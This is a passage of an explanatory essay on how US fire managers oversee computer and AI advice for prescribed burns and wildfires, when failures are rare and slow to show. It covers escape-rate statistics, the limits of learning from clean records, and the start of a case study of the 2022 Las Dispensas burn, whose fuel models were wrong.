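# Overseeing AI advice when errors are rare, catastrophic and slow to show: the case of fire management

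## How fire managers decide, and what advice computers give them

Fire management means deciding where and when vegetation burns, and how hard people should try to stop it. Agencies fight wildfires, which can start from lightning, accidents or arson. They also light prescribed fires, which are burns set on purpose under a written plan, to reduce fuel or to restore an ecosystem that depends on fire. For both jobs they take advice from computers, meaning any output that a computer system gives to a person who then decides, whether it comes from a decades-old equation or a trained neural network. The advice is usually good enough, and nearly every prescribed fire stays inside its planned area. A few escape, meaning they leave that area and are declared wildfires, and a few of those have burned down homes. An overseer therefore sees mostly successes, many of which would have happened with mediocre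 advice too, and may learn only months later that a particular piece of advice was bad.

### Who decides, and when they find out

Two decisions carry most of the risk: whether to light a prescribed fire today, and which strategy to choose for a wildfire.

In the United States, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), through which the fire agencies agree common rules, sets the minimum requirements for deciding to burn. Under the planning standards in NWCG (2022), at least three people must sign a burn plan before anyone lights the burn. A preparer writes the plan. A technical reviewer, who must be a different person and have qualified to run burns of that difficulty, checks all of it, including the fire-behaviour calculations. The agency administrator, typically a district ranger, forest supervisor or park superintendent, approves the plan and is accountable for it. The administrator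 later signs an ignition authorisation too, valid for a set period, so that the burn can go ahead on a good day even if the administrator is away. The burn boss, who runs the burn on the ground, makes the final decision and signs a go/no-go checklist on every day of ignition. The checklist in NWCG (2025) has nine factual questions, on matters such as the forecast, the crew and the permits, and then one on whether the burn boss thinks the burn can go to plan.

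Part of a prescribed burn's result shows quickly. Just before the main ignition, the burn boss lights a test fire in a spot that is easy to control and watches how it behaves. NWCG warns that tests in a cool or moist corner, or early in the day, have misled people. The whole burn may look finished by evening, but NWCG notes that a significant number of prescribed fires become declared wildfires during mop-up and patrol, when crews are only dealing with what still smoulders. It may take years to learn whether the burn slowed a later wildfire, as intended.

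Wildfire decisions begin when a fire is already burning. The agency administrator delegates authority to an incident commander, who runs the firefight. In Wyoming, Teton Interagency Fire's *2026 Incident Commander Delegation of Authority for Initial Attack* (2026) lets commanders of small and medium fires manage them and spend money, within law, policy and the administrator's direction. If a fire outlasts the first response, the administrator approves a strategy and the reasons for it in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), the federal software for analysing and recording such decisions. On a small fire, the strategy is settled within a shift or so. Large fires can run for weeks, and the administrator has to revisit the decision as the fire changes. Nobody sees how the same fire would have gone under the strategy that the administrator rejected.

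Federal officials narrowed this choice in 2026 and partly changed who makes it. In January, the Interior Department began merging the fire staff of its four land bureaus into a new U.S. Wildland Fire Service (National Interagency Fire Center, *National Fire Year Themes*, 2026). In April, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior officials to presume full suppression for every wildfire on the department's land, in a memo made public by E&E News (*Burgum’s wildfire mandate*). The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, adopted the same rule in its *Chief's 2026 Fire Letter of Intent*. Brian Fennessy, who heads the new service, says firefighters, not land agencies, will decide when a wildfire may burn (Richards, *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, 2026).

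Fire managers still choose tactics, Interior officials confirmed after three federal firefighters died in June attacking a fast-growing fire in Colorado (Bellisle and Brown, 2026, *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly*). Timothy Ingalsbee, a former federal firefighter, asked what had been at risk there that justified sending them. So managers can err either by doing too little about a fire that reaches a town or by risking firefighters' lives on one that threatened little.

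### From vegetation to a signature

Advice on a burn comes out of a chain of steps, and a mistake at one step passes into all the later ones.

The chain starts with a description of the vegetation, the slope, the direction the slope faces, and the range of weather in which the burn might happen. Real vegetation is too varied to put into an equation, so the planner assigns a fuel model, which is a standard description of a type of vegetation. It specifies how much live and dead material of each size lies on each acre, how deep the layer is, and how damp dead fuel can get before it stops carrying fire. The planner looks at the site, or at a map of it, and judges which model on a published list is the closest match. According to NWCG, people most commonly overlook that there is more fuel than they expected, or that the fuel has changed.

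The fuel model then goes into a spread equation. Nearly all US tools use the one that the engineer Richard Rothermel developed, which fire and fuels systems have used since 1972 with some adjustments from 1976, as Andrews (2018), in *The Rothermel Surface Fire Spread Model and Associated Developments*, recounts. At heart it is a ratio of heat supplied to heat required:

rate of spread = heat reaching the fuel ahead × (1 + wind factor + slope factor) ÷ heat needed to ignite that fuel

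Damp or dense fuel raises the denominator of the fraction and slows the fire, while wind and slope raise the numerator and speed it up. Fireline intensity, *I*, is the heat output per foot of the fire's edge, calculated by multiplying the rate of spread by the heat released per unit area. Flame length in feet is 0.45 × *I*^0.46, when *I* is in British thermal units per foot per second. An intensity of 100 gives flames of about 3.7 feet. If stronger wind doubles the rate of spread, intensity doubles to 200 and the flames grow to about 5.1 feet, which is above the limit of about four feet that a common rule of thumb sets for crews working with hand tools at the fire's edge.

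The planner uses these numbers to write the prescription, which sets the ranges of weather, fuel moisture or fire behaviour within which the plan allows the burn. A day at the hot, dry and windy ends of these ranges may produce more fire than intended, even though each condition is acceptable alone, so NWCG recommends a matrix that shows the predicted fire for each combination. The same predictions help planners estimate how many people and engines they need to hold the fire inside its lines, and write a contingency plan in case those aren't enough. Planners must also model the fuel just outside the boundary, where an escaped fire would burn. Failure to consider this fuel is a common factor in burns that became wildfires.

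Planners then rate the burn's complexity as low, moderate or high, which determines how senior the burn boss must be. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group describes this rating as a subjective assessment by experienced people. The plan that the administrator signs gives a flame length, a crew size and a complexity rating that follow from an earlier judgement about vegetation, and the modelling documentation is in an appendix.

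The NWCG standards let a planner override a weakness in the modelling if the planner justifies this with evidence from past burns or research, or checks it against actual fire behaviour. From here on, "override" means a recorded decision of this kind to act against the advice. A planner who accepts the model's output doesn't have to meet a comparable condition, although the technical reviewer must check the calculations.

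### What WFDSS contains

For wildfires, managers carry out these steps in WFDSS. The current version became the official system of record for federal wildfires in March 2025, and its guide, WFDSS (2025), describes its parts. When a manager starts a decision, the software draws a planning area and lists what people might want to protect inside it. A program called FSPro (Fire Spread Probability) simulates the fire many times under different weather and maps how likely each place is to burn. The manager then adds a rating of relative risk, the objectives, at least one course of action, an estimated cost, an assessment of how large an organisation the fire needs, and a written rationale. Finally, an approver publishes the decision as a permanent record.

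For years the main strategy options were full suppression, point or zone protection (defending particular places without trying to stop the whole fire), confinement within a chosen area, and monitoring. Wilcox's *Federal Wildland Fire Terminology and Systems/Tools Alignment Requirements* (2026) replaced these with two terms for federal fires. "Direct extinguishment" means working on the flame front itself, and "indirect confinement" means working away from it to steer or contain the fire. WFDSS's release notes, *Releases*, list the two new options alongside the four old ones. Anyone comparing strategies with results across 2026 will have to match the old labels to the new ones, and "indirect confinement" could cover a wide range of approaches.

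Some of the advice in WFDSS comes from simple arithmetic. The decision form in WFDSS (2026) has seven items on risk and difficulty, each scored 1 for low, 2 for moderate or 3 for high. The recommendation is a mid-sized team for a total of 9 to 14, and a complex incident management team, the largest kind, for 15 or more. A fire rated moderate on every item scores 14, so raising one item to high changes the recommendation. Managers may choose a different organisation but must write down why.

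Review is looser for a wildfire than for a planned burn. The current WFDSS does not require a separate reviewer before an approver signs. A user marks each section "Ready to Publish", and once all the required sections are marked, the decision in effect counts as reviewed. An error in the analysis can therefore reach the approver without any independent check. Time pressure presumably explains some of the difference.

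### Where the newer tools fit

Machine learning is used at several points along the chain and is most established at the start, in finding fires. Cameras that detect smoke and satellites that detect heat use trained models to pick out new ignitions, and these detections are fairly easy to check where someone can go and look. But Thomas Grübler, co-founder of the satellite company OroraTech, told Head (2026), in *AI tools for aerial firefighting prompt optimism — and caution*, that the company cannot always confirm its detections in remote areas because firefighters may never visit them.

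OroraTech also sells a learned model that predicts spread from wind, vegetation and elevation, the same job the Rothermel equation does. WFDSS offers map layers of suppression difficulty and of potential control locations, the places where a fireline may hold. These layers help managers decide where to try to stop a fire, which matters more now that letting one burn is officially no longer an option. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and colleagues are developing a system that forecasts how several fires will grow over two weeks under different levels of suppression, then calculates how to divide the crews among them. *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) describes the system as research.

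For prescribed fire, the new tools mostly help people find a suitable day. The Prescribed Burn Planner from the fire-research organisation Tall Timbers (2026) notifies users when the forecast matches conditions they have set. The NOAA Physical Sciences Laboratory's *Burn, maybe, burn?* describes a government team that instead derived the conditions from past behaviour, using more than 15,000 burn permits from northern California. The team found on average more than 15 suitable days a month, and up to 25 with slightly wider criteria, and is now working on forecasts of such days. Criteria like these usefully capture what practitioners preferred, but if many people took a risk by burning on a certain sort of day and no harm followed, the method will count that sort of day as suitable.

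Language models would fit most naturally near the end of the chain, where someone has to summarise the analysis and write the rationale. OroraTech has built a prototype AI agent that can describe the state of a fire and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Grübler said the company has not released it because "we cannot release something that you cannot trust".

US officials give AI a supporting role. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that AI is ingrained in monitoring, detection, data transfer and the distribution of information. He said people still handle strategy, action and decisions about risk, partly because they have experience that AI lacks ("The machine doesn't have 30 years of experience fighting fire"). A model may also lack local knowledge, such as the fact that the residents at the end of a road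 have no cars. Fallon thinks crew-allocation research has potential, but that nobody yet knows how much.

Not everyone thinks the line is so clear in practice. In a white paper that Head discusses, Todd O'Hara, who runs the aerial-firefighting data company TracPlus, argues that AI already shapes firefighting decisions and that most agencies have never formally decided whether this is acceptable or who answers for a mistake. Grübler wants people without deep fire expertise to be able to use the tools, since more and more of them will have to manage fires. That is a reasonable aim, but these users would lack the thirty years of experience that Fallon's safeguard depends on.

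### Reliance, too much and too little

Whether a person stays in control depends on what they do with the advice. Reliance is the degree to which someone's decision follows the advice. Trust is an attitude, so a burn boss may distrust a program for a whole career and still do what it recommends every time. If a burn boss plans to bring one engine but orders a second after seeing a prediction of five-foot flames, they are relying on the prediction, and there is nothing wrong with that if the prediction is sound.

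Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. Suppose a planner chooses a fuel model for light grass, but heavy logs lie hidden under the grass. The program predicts low flames, so the burn boss lights the unit with a small crew. This is overreliance even if the wind stays calm and the burn goes well, so it is hard to detect from results. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

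Underreliance, the opposite mistake, is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. An FSPro map might show a high and well-founded probability that a fire will cross a ridge and reach a subdivision, but an administrator who has watched fires stall on that ridge for twenty years might send the crews elsewhere. Here too, the fire may happen to stall again, and the administrator will become more confident.

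### How far evidence from older models carries over

Most of the evidence on these mistakes in fire management concerns conventional models: the Rothermel equation, the programs built around it, and WFDSS. Agencies have not used learned systems long enough to build a comparable record, so how far this evidence applies to them depends on which parts of the problem they share.

Fire disasters are rare and slow to show, whatever software people use. Their rarity may even hurt learned systems more, because training requires examples. According to Falconer, the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for the US Congress, has warned that limited data on rare events can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires. Bad inputs are also a problem for learned systems and conventional software alike. O'Hara points out that a system working from degraded sensor data shows no warning and that its outputs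 look the same as ever. The same is true of an equation with the wrong fuel model in it, or of ordinary software with a bug. The WFDSS release notes, for example, list a fix for an error that made certain edits to tree-canopy values come out ten times too large.

Opacity is a new problem with neural networks. An analyst who doubts a Rothermel prediction can trace it back through the wind factor and the fuel load to the number that looks wrong. The calculations inside a neural network are too complex for anyone to verify this way, as Head explains, so a reviewer can only test the outputs. Explanations are also a new problem. Conventional programs produce numbers and maps, and a person has to argue from them. A language model can write the argument too, in prose that is just as confident and smooth when the underlying analysis is wrong. Evidence on how managers treat a flame-length table is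 therefore a weak guide to how they would treat an argument written by a language model.

Finally, experience with a forecasting tool may not carry over when the tool changes. A burn boss with thirty years of experience has used essentially the same spread equation all that time, and has had time to learn where it predicts too high or too low. A developer may retrain a machine-learning model every season, so last year's experience was with a different model. Conventional tools change too. WFDSS has switched its default vegetation data and fixed faults in how FSPro handles barriers to fire spread, and either change can alter a forecast. But its developers can explain those changes in terms a fire manager can understand, whereas retraining can change a neural network's behaviour in ways its developers discover only by testing.

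## What a record of few failures can teach an overseer

A burn boss who has used the same spread equation for thirty years has a long record to judge it by, but nearly every entry is a success. How much anyone can learn from the record depends on how rare failures are, and one of the two official figures for the failure rate is almost twice the other.

### How often burns escape

In a review of its own prescribed fire programme, the U.S. Forest Service (2022) reported that it lights about 4,500 fires a year and that 99.84 percent go according to plan. The other 0.16 percent is about seven escapes a year. In its audit *Forest Service* (2024), the Government Accountability Office reported 43 escapes in about 50,000 burns from 2012 to 2021, a rate of only 0.09 percent.

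Luck can't explain the gap. At 0.16 percent, 50,000 burns would produce about 80 escapes, with a standard deviation of about nine, so 43 is four standard deviations too few. More likely the two figures cover different years. An agency count in The Christian Science Monitor's *Prescribed fires* lists 128 escapes in 86,571 burns from 2003 to 2021. That is 0.15 percent, so the agency's 0.16 percent probably covers roughly the same period. The count also works out to 6.7 escapes a year, which may be why the agency's chief at the time wrote of about six a year (Moore (2022), in *From the Chief's Desk*) and GAO wrote of about seven. Subtracting GAO's decade from the longer count leaves about 85 escapes in 36,600 burns for 2003 to 2011, or 0.23 percent. The 99.84 percent therefore seems to average GAO's decade with earlier years in which burns escaped more often.

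Prescribed burns escaped more often in earlier decades. The U.S. Forest Service's *Southern Region Prescribed Fire Review* (2012) gives a national rate of about 1 escape in 100 burns in the 1990s and 1 in 300 in the 2000s, compared with about 1 in 1,160 implied by GAO's figure.

Part of this improvement is probably real. The regional reviewers credited better training for burn bosses, better forecasts, and procedures that practitioners worked out after escapes and near misses. But a fire counts as an escape only if a manager declares it one, and the reviewers noted that policy gave local managers wide discretion over when to do so. Some had declared escapes because a neighbour might file a claim or because smoke lingered, though neither required it. GAO describes a fire that stayed inside its natural barriers for weeks until managers declared it a wildfire so that they could pay for aircraft.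 Conversely, under the 2012 policy a crew that quickly caught a fire outside its lines might not have had to declare anything. "According to plan" therefore means that nobody declared a wildfire, and some of the fall in the rate could come from changes in when managers do so.

The national rate also averages across very different places. Only five of GAO's 43 escapes happened in the Southern Region, which was carrying out more than 1,200 burns a year in 2012. If it kept up that pace, its escape rate for the decade was about 0.04 percent, and the rate everywhere else was about 0.10 percent. On that estimate, the national figure understates the risk for a burn boss in Utah.

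GAO also lists complexity ratings for the escapes, with 12 from burns rated low, 29 from moderate and two from high. Crews may take more care on difficult burns, or they may light few of them. Without the number of burns at each rating, nobody can tell whether higher-rated burns are more likely to escape.

### What 400 clean burns are worth

Take a burn boss who has run 400 burns. That is a lot: the Southern Region's burns work out at about 75 a year for each of its 16 administrative units, so 400 would be more than five years' work for a whole unit. If every burn independently has a 0.16 percent chance of escaping, the chance of getting through all 400 without an escape is

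0.9984^400 ≈ 0.527

or about 53 percent. More than half of burn bosses with this much experience and an average level of risk would never have seen one of their burns escape. At GAO's lower rate the share is 71 percent.

But worse practice often produces the same record. If a burn boss's burns are twice as risky as average, perhaps because of misplaced trust in a fuel model, the chance of 400 clean burns is still 28 percent. At five times the average risk, it is 4 percent. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence of safety. An overseer who initially thought average risk and double risk equally likely should, after 400 clean burns, favour average risk by just under 2 to 1.

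Escapes that cause the damage people fear are even rarer. Only six of GAO's 43 escapes damaged structures, which is about one such escape in every 8,300 burns. At that rate, around 95 percent of burn bosses who had run 400 burns would never have had one.

There is a quick way to see what a clean record can rule out. Suppose that *n* burns have produced no escapes, and look for the highest escape rate *p* that would still give such a record 5 percent of the time:

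(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for any *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

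For 400 clean burns, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75 percent, nearly five times the national rate. A burn boss would need about 1,875 burns in a row without an escape to bring the limit down to the national rate.

The 0.75 percent is the highest rate consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence, not the likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits in a decision to be conservative may give bad results, and recommends starting from everything already known. For a burn boss, that includes the national record. Suppose an overseer gives that record the same weight as 625 of the burn boss's own burns with one escape, a rate of 0.16 percent. Adding 400 clean burns brings the rate to one escape in 1,025, or about 0.10 percent. That is a sensible estimate, but most of it comes from other people's burns, and a new tool has no such history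 to draw on.

Comparing two tools is harder than judging one. Suppose an agency introduces a new planning tool and wants to know whether it has doubled the escape rate, from 0.16 to 0.32 percent. The usual approximation for the number of burns needed with each tool is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 holds the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. Filling in the rates gives

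*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.001597 + 0.003190) ÷ 0.00000256 ≈ 14,700

The entire national programme carries out 4,500 burns a year, so testing each tool would take all of its burns for a little over three years. If the assumed rates were right, the agency would see about 24 escapes with one tool and about 47 with the other, so the test would result in about two dozen extra escapes. With GAO's lower rate as the baseline, the same test would take about 27,300 burns with each tool.

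Even these numbers are optimistic, because they treat burns as independent when burns in the same drought share a risk. GAO's list has nine escapes in 2021 and eight in 2018 but only one each in 2014 and 2019, and the Southern Region several times had a run of escapes within two or three weeks. When failures cluster like this, 14,700 burns carry less information than the formula assumes. Burning has also declined. OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026) cites an NPR analysis that found the Forest Service burned only about half as many acres in 2025 as in 2023 or 2024. If the number of burns fell in proportion, each half of the comparison would take six and a half years, and a developer who retrains a model every season would have replaced it several times by then.

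### A small error in the odds can reverse the decision

The record matters because somebody has to decide whether to light the next burn. The basic rule is to burn if

chance of escape × loss if it escapes < benefit of burning

The Washington Post's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* (2026) covers a study which found that setting fires and letting low-severity ones burn can significantly lower the chance of an extreme fire in the same place later. The benefit is mostly that future wildfires do less damage, so it arrives years afterwards, if a wildfire comes at all.

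Usually the alternative to burning today is burning on a better day, so "benefit" should mean what the agency gains by not waiting. That gain can be smaller than it seems at the time. GAO found that some staff felt pressure to go ahead despite their concerns about the weather or the crew, because the project might otherwise slip to the next season or lose its funding. But the Southern Region's reviewers pointed out that fuel keeps building up while a burn is on hold, which can make the eventual burn riskier.

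The table below uses round numbers for illustration only. Burning is worth $100,000, and an escape costs $50 million. The break-even chance of escape is $100,000 ÷ $50 million, or 0.2 percent. The chance given in the advice is 0.1 percent, so the agency burns.

| | The advice is right: 0.1% | The true chance is five times higher: 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per burn | $50,000 | $250,000 |
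| Benefit per burn | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Correct decision | Burn | Don't burn |
| Burns that don't escape | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Chance of no escape in 20 burns | 98% | 90% |
| Chance of no escape in 100 burns | 90% | 61% |

Each burn that follows the bad advice has an expected net cost of $150,000. But 99.5 percent of these burns go well, so an agency that lights 100 of them will probably see no escapes. It could reasonably conclude that it had gained $10 million in benefits and lost nothing.

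In practice the error would be even harder to see, because burn planning tools mostly give flame lengths and rates of spread, and someone has to use judgement to turn these into a chance of escape. If the burn goes wrong, either the prediction or the judgement could be at fault. The loss and the benefit are also estimates, and underestimating the loss by a factor of five would have the same effect on the decision.

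### Why the average loss misleads

So far "the loss" has been one number, but losses from escapes vary enormously. In GAO's list, the median escape burned 68 acres outside its planned boundary. The mean works out at about 2,080 acres, roughly thirty times as much, because a few fires were huge. The five largest escapes burned 76 percent of the total of roughly 89,600 acres, while the 24 that stayed below 100 acres together burned less than 1 percent.

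Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Its average depends largely on whether the sample includes one of the extreme cases, and GAO's decade ended just before the most extreme one. In April 2022, two burns in New Mexico escaped and merged into the Hermits Peak/Calf Canyon Fire, which burned more than 340,000 acres and destroyed at least 160 homes and over 900 other structures. That is nearly four times the combined area of all 43 earlier escapes. Counting it as two more escapes raises the mean from about 2,080 acres to about 9,500. Anyone who used the 2012–2021 average to assess a burn in early 2022 would therefore have relied on a figure that was too low by a factor of more than four, and more careful analysis could not have corrected it because the data did not yet include the fire.

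Researchers often exclude extreme cases, for good reasons. *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* (Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues, 2025) treats escapes of more than 5,000 acres as outliers and leaves them out of its main analysis of burned area over time, because a single one could make a whole month look dangerous. Excluding them makes sense for finding seasonal patterns, but not for estimating losses. The same cut-off would remove six fires from GAO's national list, along with 83 percent of the acreage.

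Acres are only a rough measure of loss. The largest escape on GAO's list burned nearly 21,000 acres of a North Carolina forest with reported damage only to natural resources, while a 14-acre escape in Alabama damaged structures. The loss depends on what lies downwind, so an overseer would do better to estimate how far this fire could run on a bad day, and what it would reach, than to multiply the odds of an escape by the average loss. That estimate relies on a spread model for the fuel outside the boundary, so a wrong fuel model there can distort both the estimated loss and the estimated odds.

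### Burns that nobody lit

Everything above assumes that each piece of advice leads to a burn with an observed outcome. When the AI advises waiting and the burn boss waits, nobody finds out whether the burn would have escaped. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which cases get an observed outcome, or "label", so those cases are not a fair sample.

Suppose a program predicts dangerous fire behaviour on 50 days. The burn boss stays home on 45 of them. On the other five, the burn boss knows that a ridge shelters the unit, overrides the warning, and has five good burns. In the record, the only five warnings that anyone can check were wrong. The program may have been right about most of the other 45. The burn boss chose those five days because there was a reason to doubt the program, so they are weak evidence of how accurate it is in general.

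Cancelled burns often leave almost no record. In May 2022, after the New Mexico escapes, the Forest Service paused all its prescribed burning for 90 days. When The Christian Science Monitor asked how many burns this had cancelled, a spokesperson said it was very difficult to estimate, partly because a burn goes ahead only when several conditions, including the weather, are right.

Missing records can also make burning look far more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues collected 310 records of escapes in California from 1991 to 2020, and 4,679 records of prescribed fires. Dividing the first number by the second would give an escape rate of 6.6 percent, about forty times the national figure, but they warn against doing this. The two sets come from different sources. A large escape from private land usually ends up in a wildfire database, but nobody systematically records the private burns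 that go well.

### Why one bad experience can last

An escape also affects which burns happen next. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described how this distorts learning. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

Two hypothetical districts try the same new tool, which is no riskier than average. In the first, a burn escapes on the 50th attempt. The district's observed escape rate is now 2 percent, more than twelve times the true rate, so it drops the tool. It then collects no more evidence, so its estimate stays at 2 percent. The second district has 50 burns without an escape and an observed rate of zero. This is also wrong, but the district keeps using the tool, and an escape will eventually correct the estimate. Because only the undeserved bad opinions last, the tool ends up with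 a worse reputation across many districts than it deserves, even if each district reacts sensibly to what it has seen.

When failures are this rare, correcting an overly good opinion of a tool can take longer than a career. Fire management can therefore have many people who trust a tool too much because nothing has gone wrong yet, alongside a few who saw it fail and will never use it again.

Li and colleagues note that escaped burns can lead to nationwide suspensions, which add to the backlog of burns and make later plans harder to approve. But the Forest Service resumed burning after the best-known suspension, its 2022 pause, and in fiscal 2023 it reported 1.95 million acres of prescribed fire, well above the roughly 1.3 million it had given as its yearly average. An agency with a legal mandate and a budget for burning can resume after a suspension, but smaller operators may not be able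 to. Prescribed burners told Dickie (2026), in *Are Multibillion-Dollar Wildfire Payouts Undermining Efforts to Make Forests Less Flammable?*, that the prospect of costly litigation and rising insurance rates are complicating their work. If those costs drive careful burners out, their good results will be missing from the record that insurers and courts could learn from.

### Why most warnings turn out to be false

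Even a very good system for warning an agency that a burn will escape would mostly give false alarms, because few burns escape.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the burns that would escape and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the burns that wouldn't. These numbers are invented, and generous. Among 100,000 burns at the 0.16 percent rate, if crews lit every one regardless of the warnings, the results would be:

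| | Would escape | Would not escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 144 | 4,992 | 5,136 |
| No warning | 16 | 94,848 | 94,864 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Only 144 of the 5,136 warnings are right, or 2.8 percent. The share is this low because escapes are rare, not because the detector is faulty. There are 624 safe burns for every escape, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of safe burns produces far more false warnings than correct ones. For half of its warnings to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 700 safe burns.

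It may still be right to obey such a warning. It raises the estimated chance of escape from 0.16 to 2.8 percent, well above the break-even point of 0.2 percent under the illustrative costs used earlier. At 2.8 percent, the expected loss is $1.4 million for a benefit of $100,000. A burn boss should therefore call off the burn even while believing that it would almost certainly have been fine, and most people would find it hard to keep making that decision.

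Experience won't make the warnings easier to judge. Over 400 burns, a burn boss would get about 20 of them. A burn boss who ignored them all would have a 56 percent chance of never seeing one come true, and could reasonably remember the detector as useless, while one who obeyed them all would call off 20 burns with no way of knowing whether any of the cancellations had made a difference.

### Which judgements experience can improve

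If we can learn so little from outcomes, how far should we trust an experienced burn boss who disagrees with the computer? In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement fails, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts who get it right, beginning with the commanders of firefighting companies. They expected to disagree but report that they mostly didn't.

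Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can observe reliably indicate what happens next. The person must also have had a real chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler set out much the same requirements in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of being right.

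Klein's commanders, who fought fires in buildings, met both conditions fairly well. They usually considered only one plan. They recognised the kind of fire, imagined how the plan would play out, and adjusted it or moved on to another if they saw a problem. They had more than a decade of real and simulated fires to draw on, and a commander who misjudged how flames would spread through a house would generally find out soon.

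Some of a burn boss's judgments get quick feedback. Every burn offers hours of practice at guessing how high the flames will get in a given grass, or what a shift in the wind will do, and the burn boss sees within minutes whether the guess was right. If a burn boss watches the test fire and says it is burning hotter than the program predicted, there is good reason to believe the burn boss and override the program.

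The cues for judging whether a burn will escape are moderately informative. Wind speed had the most influence on the risk of the environmental conditions that Li and colleagues analysed. But the relationship between cues and outcomes may be changing. Moore wrote in 2022 that "fires are outpacing our models," and they could also be outpacing people's instincts, which were formed in the same older climate.

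Burn bosses get much worse feedback. At the national rate, a burn boss can expect 0.64 escapes in 400 burns, and the few that happen can take weeks to show. In January 2012, a crew on Florida's Apalachicola National Forest lit a burn that met its objectives and stayed inside its lines until wind and dry air revived the smouldering soil 16 days later. The Calf Canyon burn smouldered from January to April 2022. By the time an escape shows, the burn boss may have finished several other burns and counted that one as a success. When an escape is declared, the declaration may reflect a manager's need for aircraft more than any mistake in the plan.

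Feedback on wildfire strategy is even poorer, because nobody sees what the rejected strategy would have done. Overseers can partly compensate by checking predictions whose results arrive often and quickly, such as humidity forecasts, but this tests only those parts of the advice.

Outsiders also have trouble telling who the real experts are. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their peers' opinion and a history of good outcomes. That works for commanders whose colleagues can see that a fire would have spread less under somebody else, but in prescribed burning nearly everyone has a history of good outcomes. A burn boss who overrides a warning because "we've never lost one here" may well be right, but even if burning there were twice as risky as average, 400 burns would still produce a clean record more than a quarter of the time.

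## The 2022 Las Dispensas burn: how a wrong model passed review

On 6 April 2022, the Las Dispensas prescribed burn in northern New Mexico escaped within about five hours of the first ignition and became the Hermits Peak Fire. The burn boss had run at least 12 burns as a fully qualified burn boss since 2015, far too few for their results to expose a bad calculation. The people who checked the plan and the crew on the day had to catch any such error. The fullest account is the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022). The agency's chief gave the review team three weeks.

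### A plan written in 2019

The Gallinas watershed supplies water to about 17,000 people in and around the city of Las Vegas, New Mexico. In 2000 a severe wildfire in the next valley sent ash and sediment into the city's waterworks. A century of putting out fires had left the pine forest dense, with 700 to 1,000 trees per acre. The Forest Service decided to thin it and then burn it, so that the next wildfire would stay out of the treetops.

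A planner finished the burn plan, the U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas Watershed RX* (2022), in December 2019. The planner predicted the fire's behavior with BehavePlus, a program built around the Rothermel equation, using four fuel models from a standard set of 13. Model 8 represented compact needle litter under a closed canopy, model 9 ponderosa pine, model 10 dry mixed conifer forest, and model 11 the same forest with cut debris, or slash, on the ground.

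The review team concluded that the plan needed two more fuel models. Model 2 describes grass, which had spread under the trees after crews thinned the forest in 2008 and let in more light. The 2014 edition of LANDFIRE, a national vegetation map made from satellite data, already showed a good deal of model 2 in Unit 10, the roughly 150 acres the crew later burned. Model 12 describes heavier slash. When contractors cleared the firelines in the summer of 2021, they dragged the debris at least 66 feet into the unit and left it up to two feet deep.

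Model 2 was therefore missing from the start, while model 12 only became necessary a year and a half after the planner had finished. The agency administrator approved the plan in January 2020 and again in October 2021, about three months after the contractors left, but the fuel models were not changed. When the review came out, New Mexico's governor, Michelle Lujan Grisham, said in a statement from her office, *Governor condemns missteps identified by Forest Service review of prescribed burn* (2022), that she found it hard to understand how officials could keep re-approving an old plan without adjusting it for drought.

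The omissions made a large difference. The review team compared the models at a wind speed of 25 miles per hour, the top of the prescription:

| Fuel model | In the plan? | Rate of spread (chains per hour) | Flame length (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, the fastest of the four used | Yes | about 20 | just under 8 |
| 12, heavier slash | No | about 36 | about 12 |
| 2, grass under open trees | No | about 114 | about 11 |

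A chain is a surveyor's unit of 66 feet, so 80 chains make a mile. In the grass model the fire spreads almost a mile and a half in an hour, compared with a quarter of a mile in the fastest model the planner used.

### Why 22.8 should have been at least 48

The planner then had to work out how many people it would take to stop the fire if it crossed the line. Foresters measure both how fast a fire spreads and how fast a crew can clear a fireline in chains per hour. The plan used a spread rate of 22.8 chains per hour, apparently from model 10, as the line-building rate that crews had to exceed.

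But a crew that builds line as fast as the fire advances will lose. When the front of a fire moves forward by one chain, the fire gets about one chain longer on its left side and one chain longer on its right, and the crew has to contain both. Just keeping up with the two flanks takes about

2 × 22.8 = 45.6 chains per hour

and the crew must go a little faster still to get around the front. BehavePlus has a module called CONTAIN that works out this race between the crew and the fire's growing edge. The review team found that it required at least 48 chains per hour, even under the most optimistic settings.

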